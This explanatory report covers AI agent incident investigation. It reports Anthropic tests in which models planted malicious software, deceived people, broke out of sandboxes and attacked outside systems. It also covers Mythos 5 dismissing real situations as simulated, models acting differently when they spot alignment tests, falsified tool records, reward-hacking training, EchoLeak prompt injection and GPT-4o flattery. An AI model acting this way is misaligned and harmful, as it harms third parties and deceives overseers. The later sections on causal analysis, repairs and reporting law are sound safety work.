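A few transcripts can't show how common a behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The table also includes two other tests. In a second Anthropic test, models could finish coding tasks only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a set of 100 simulated hacking exercises similar to Anthropic's.

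| Model | Severely harmful action (150 runs) | 95% interval | Tried to leave the sandbox | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 75–87% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 24–39% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 26–41% | 0% | 0.3% |

The intervals assume 150 runs for each model, which is the natural reading of Anthropic's "out of 150 runs". If the three models had split 150 runs equally, none could have scored exactly 31 or 33 per cent. The intervals account only for chance, not for the choice of scenarios.

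Mythos 5 clearly behaved worst in the hacking exercises, but the newest models didn't behave best. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21 and 22 per cent of runs, and Sonnet 5 did so in 12 per cent. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried more often, at 70 per cent.

These rates may not carry over to real systems, for several reasons. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake, and it was right. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs; in the others it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. A language model wrote the messages in the exercise, and if they sound that way, it is reasonable to conclude that the exercise is fake. A model that behaves badly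 only when it has correctly spotted a simulation might be safe on the real internet. The incident is the best evidence that Mythos 5 is not, because there it wrongly concluded that the situation was fake.

The automated auditor that ran the exercises also tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions occur in ordinary use.

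Other effects could make the newer models look safer than they are. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. They may have behaved better because they recognised the test, and the researchers say they can't separate this effect from a real improvement.

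Mythos 5.1's rates also differed between the two sets of exercises, at 33 per cent in one and 0.3 per cent in the other. The rates are for different actions, so they don't conflict, but they show how much a rate can depend on test design.

Anthropic tried a more direct comparison by putting newer models into the recorded runs for a single turn. At action 67, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of attempts, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours. Anthropic cautions that a model continuing another model's transcript may not behave as it would in its own run.

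### Looking for a cause in training

The resampling experiments showed what kept the run going, but not why Mythos 5 reasoned this way in the first place. Anthropic searched the model's training and found no single root cause.

Anthropic first wrote 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, ran each five times per model and had a language model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 1. Mythos 5 had a median of 4, and most older models scored between 5 and 7. Newer models generally did better, but most of the older models scored worse than Mythos 5 and still did much less harm in the hacking exercises, so biased reasoning can't be the only thing that set Mythos 5 apart.

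Anthropic then looked for the same habit in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The share of Mythos 5's episodes containing mild biased reasoning fell from about 3.4 per cent early in this stage to 2 per cent late in it. Most cases were mundane. For example, the model would decide that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. Anthropic concludes from the fall that training wasn't obviously rewarding the habit. These figures are averages, though, so training could still have rewarded it in a few kinds of task.

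The closest match to the incident occurred in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes, when the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by writing that a website was only simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The websites really were simulated, as are many of Anthropic's training environments, so a model may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't tested it by changing the training.

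Anthropic did run that kind of test on another possible cause, the lack of training exercises that taught appropriate limits. While developing Mythos 5, it had trained one version with a few early exercises of this kind, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released a second version without them, partly because it feared they made the model lazy and partly because staff found the second version much more usable. After the incidents, it resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a larger set of these exercises. The average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

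This is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence that leaving them out caused the incident. The new set was broader than the one Anthropic had dropped, and Anthropic's tests at the time had found only a small difference between the two versions. Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake and says it probably contributed to the incident.

Another possible cause is training on flawed tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, and in simulations it became willing to attack outside systems to finish a task. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so. Training of this kind can therefore produce similar behaviour. It is unknown whether it did so in Mythos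 5, which was among the models that never attacked in that test.

### METR's investigation

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If it began when Anthropic announced the agreement, the first term would have ended in early November. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR had published no findings on any of these incidents.

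METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic that could easily be confused with this one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted it.

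Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 case, so outsiders can compare the quoted reasoning with the actions around it. For now, they can't check the search of 481 million transcripts or the account of training without access to Anthropic's records. The day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected small errors in its account, changing the time the malicious package had stayed online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one.

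## Reporting a cause and fixing behaviour that is only partly explained

Anthropic had to withdraw its claim about what Claude "believed" because the claim was based on Claude's own words. An investigator can avoid this mistake by stating what kind of evidence supports each claim.

A recorded fact comes from a log or document, preferably one the agent couldn't alter. An executed intervention shows what happened when someone changed one thing in the run and let the agent continue. A rate is how often something happened in fresh runs under stated conditions. The agent's statement proves only that the agent produced those words. Anything nobody has tested is conjecture. These grades aren't a simple ranking, because even a perfect log can't show that an error caused the outcome.

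A finding on the filter order might look like this if the tests had shown that the failure needed both errors:

| Statement | Grade |
|---|---|
| The request was for 40 filters. The agent ordered 40 packs of 100. | Recorded fact |
| At step 14, the agent noted a pack size of 1 from a page that listed packs of 100. At step 31, it skipped a comparison with past orders that its instructions required. | Recorded fact |
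| With both errors left in, 180 of 200 restarts ended in an order for 40 packs. Correcting the note reduced this to 20 of 200. So did making the comparison, and so did doing both. | Executed intervention |
| In fresh runs with this page and request, the agent made the same mistake 15 times in 1,000 (95% interval 0.9 to 2.5 per cent). With the pack size printed beside the price, it did so once in 1,000. | Rate under stated conditions |
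| The agent said it ordered 40 packs because of a bulk discount. With the discount removed, 178 of 200 restarts still ended in that order. | Agent's statement, which an intervention did not support |
| The agent may treat a low price as a sign of a single item. Raising the price cut the mistake to 2 in 1,000, but nobody has examined the model's internal calculations. | Conjecture |
| Nobody knows why the agent skipped the comparison, why a tenth of the corrected restarts still failed, or why the agent failed more often in service (20 of 400 runs) than in tests. | Unknown |

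The maintenance manager can act on this without a complete account of the model.

### What a causal claim should come with

Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who argue that claims about an agent's history need an executed test, propose three items for anyone who reports such a claim:

1. The result of that test, or an estimate from a validated method, with its uncertainty.
2. A replay certificate, which is a measurement of how often restored runs agree with the original.
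3. A control in which the investigator restores the run, changes nothing and compares the result with the live run.

In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments, the restored copies always agreed with one another but differed from the live run in up to 20 of 24 cases. Without the control, an investigator comparing only the copies would have concluded that the restoration was perfect.

How faithful a replay must be depends on the claim it supports. A claim about a single run, such as "This run would have ended in 40 filters", needs an exact replay. A claim about a failure rate, such as "Correcting the note lowers the failure rate", needs only restored runs that fail about as often as live ones, within a margin chosen in advance. Exact replay may not be possible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to one hosted model with the same seed, none of the four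 responses they could compare matched.

The planned experiments, which haven't been run yet, would also help people choose a repair. If removing errors from the history restores success, the operator should edit the history. If the apparent source of a message matters more than its content, the software should label sources differently. If a long history of harmless text does as much damage, the problem is the length, and neither repair will help.

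### Contributing conditions instead of a root cause

The finding above lists two errors, but the hospital also let the agent place an order of any size, and the supplier printed the pack size far from the price. Accident investigators are used to several causes contributing to one accident. In aviation, they use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to look for causes at four levels, from a company's practices and supervision down to the conditions and actions just before an accident.

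Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this idea and sort contributing conditions into three types.

| Type | What it covers | Possible example in the filter order |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the software around the model | The software didn't check that the agent had made the comparison |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The page layout, and permission to place orders of any size |
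| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The misread pack size and the skipped comparison |

"Cognitive" here describes visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. The categories can overlap, and their main use is to show who could change what. The developer can change the software, the hospital can change the permissions, and the supplier can change the page.

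Sometimes there may be no single cause. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this.

Ezell and colleagues also tried their scheme on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker's email extract private data. Public documents didn't show whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or had recognised them and complied anyway. To settle such questions, Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model and system version, the settings, the tools and a redacted log. Developers would keep the full logs and a history of system changes for investigators who ask.

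The scheme produces hypotheses, so every entry in the table is conjecture until someone tests it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and mentions work that applies fault trees to AI incidents. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards through conditions joined by "and" or "or". In the filter order, the intervention results justify an "and" between the two errors. The work on AI incidents used language models to infer possible causes from written reports, which can suggest a tree but can't show which joins are right.

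### Whether a repair beats running the agent again

A repair can seem to work only because the agent had another try. Luan and colleagues compared several repair methods with a plain rerun on their 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Rerun with advice from a separate critic | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
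| Rerun after the agent reflects on its failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervene at a step with visible symptoms | 1 | 20.1% |

The agent recovered from 4.3 per cent of the failures with reflection, and from slightly more when it was run again without any advice. Without the plain rerun for comparison, a developer might have credited reflection with those repairs.

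The most successful method looked for four kinds of symptom, such as ignoring a constraint or repeating earlier work. When a step looked suspicious enough, the system rebuilt the run up to that point, added an instruction to address the symptom and let the agents continue. This is good evidence that targeted repairs can work better than chance, although four in five failures remained. The experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the instruction, and it used only one model.

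An accepted answer may not mean that the problem has been fixed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the agents never obtained the weather records. In a plain rerun, they correctly answered 30 per cent but said they had relied on general historical patterns, so the original problem of the missing records remained.

The purchasing agent usually gets the order right even without a repair, so one good order afterwards is almost no evidence that the repair worked. A better test of a repair to the comparison step is to restart from step 15 with the wrong note in place, where 90 per cent of runs fail without the repair. If 20 restarts with the repair all succeed, chance is not a plausible explanation. Testing whether the agent still misreads the page requires fresh runs from before step 14, because the restarts already contain the wrong note.

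### Minimal repair families

An operator also needs to know whether one repair is enough. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, define a minimal repair family as every set of corrections that restores success and contains no smaller set that would also do so. If p(S) is the share of replays that succeed after someone corrects the steps in S, and θ is the success rate required, the family is

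F = {S : 1 ≤ |S| ≤ q, p(S) ≥ θ, and p(T) < θ for every smaller set T within S}

where q is the largest number of corrections considered. Suppose the hospital requires a success rate of 80 per cent. If the bad order needed both errors, the family is {14} and {31}. If either error was enough by itself, the family is the single set {14, 31}. Unlike the Shapley values, the family therefore shows whether the hospital needs one repair or both.

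Li and colleagues search for families of one or two corrections in runs by several agents:

1. Draw a diagram of which messages influenced which, and discard any that couldn't have affected the failure.
2. Replace each remaining message with a correct version, one at a time, and replay the rest.
3. Test pairs of messages, skipping any pair in which one correction was already enough. Consider only pairs from different agents where neither message influenced the other and both influenced some later step.

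On 90 simulated failures, this search found the exact family every time and needed an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for testing every message and every pair of messages. It also found every family in 24 arithmetic tasks done by four agents built on a small language model, using 10 model calls instead of 21. Correcting one message at a time missed every case that needed two corrections.

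These tests were easier than a real investigation because Li and colleagues had planted the errors and so had a correct version of each message. The diagram also has to be nearly complete. Hiding 10 per cent of its links in the simulated cases reduced the share of exact answers from 100 to 55 per cent.

The method doesn't cover the filter order, because one agent made both errors and the first could have influenced the second. The restarts that corrected neither error, one error or both already give its family.

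### Repairs that need no account of the model

Some fixes limit the damage whatever the cause. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among their contextual factors, and the purchasing agent had more access than it needed. The hospital could let it prepare orders but not submit them, or restrict it to approved suppliers and a maximum quantity.

The maximum has to count filters rather than packs. The agent ordered 40 packs, so a rule that checked only the number 40 would have allowed the order. A spending limit is simpler, but an order for cheap filters might not reach it. Either limit would also miss smaller mistakes. If the limit were 500 items, an order for four packs instead of four filters would pass.

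Asking a person to confirm large or irreversible orders has a similar weakness. If the confirmation screen shows the agent's summary, "40 filters", the person will probably approve it. The screen should take the pack size from the supplier's data and show "40 packs of 100, 4,000 filters in total". Confirmation also works best when it is rare, because someone who approves 200 orders a day is likely to stop reading them.

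The failed run can become a set of regression tests, which developers repeat after every change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. Each part of the repair needs its own test:

- **The quantity limit:** replay the recorded order once, which is enough because the limit is ordinary code.
- **The comparison with past orders:** restart from step 15 with the wrong note several times.
- **The misreading:** run the agent afresh on the original page at least 200 times, which gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching the old error rate.

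The tests should include requests that the agent handled well before the repair, since a new instruction could make it handle them worse. The hospital has to compare success rates before and after the repair, or it may blame the repair for ordinary variation.

A repair that works in one place may fail elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and the business lost money. It did much better in Anthropic's offices with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

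### Who must be told

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link with the AI system or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, so they can't wait for a full explanation. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these outer limits, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

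| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

An incomplete first report is acceptable if a complete one follows. The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A hasty repair could break the law and destroy evidence. Deployers must tell the provider "immediately". The Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

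The amended text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the chapter containing Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with the logging duties, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, Article 73 appears to apply to no systems. Gardhouse and colleagues add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The filter order would probably never have to be reported under Article 73.

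Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed a voluntary code that sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that unintended behaviour without demonstrable harm has no obvious deadline, and that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, nevertheless consider that attack reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

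In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. None of these laws would cover a hospital that merely uses an agent.

The three laws share a narrow definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Writing in July, they doubted that the Hugging Face attack qualified, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found falsified tool records, which strengthens the case for deception but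 doesn't settle whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether such a law applies, even though reporting is meant to bring out that information. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected or revealed a safety failure. An investigator can usually establish this from the record, long before anyone knows why the agent acted as it did.

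### Responsibility without a full explanation

An operator can be responsible for behaviour that it can't fully explain. Negligence law generally asks whether someone took reasonable care, and a court can often answer that without knowing what happened inside a model. The hospital let the agent place orders of any size without approval. It could have predicted that the agent would sometimes get a quantity wrong, even if it couldn't have predicted this misreading, and a limit would have been very little burden.

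The main objection is that it is unfair to blame someone for an outcome nobody could foresee. This has some force when an agent fails in a new way and the operator had taken sensible precautions, but much less when the same failure recurs. Once the hospital has an estimated error rate of 1.5 per cent on certain pages, it would struggle to justify leaving the agent's permissions unchanged.

That could discourage operators from investigating at all, since a careful finding is also evidence of what they knew. Reporting rules can reduce this problem. The Commission doesn't treat a report on a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or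 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and affected users may sue.

Dividing responsibility is harder, a difficulty Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, another company may have built the agent around it, and only the hospital knows what permissions it granted. Each can say that it lacks the information to explain the failure. Intervention experiments can show which changes would have prevented the bad order, but they don't determine who should have made one when several parties could have. The hospital's contracts can settle some of this in advance by stating who pays for bad orders, who must maintain each safeguard and which records each company must hand over.
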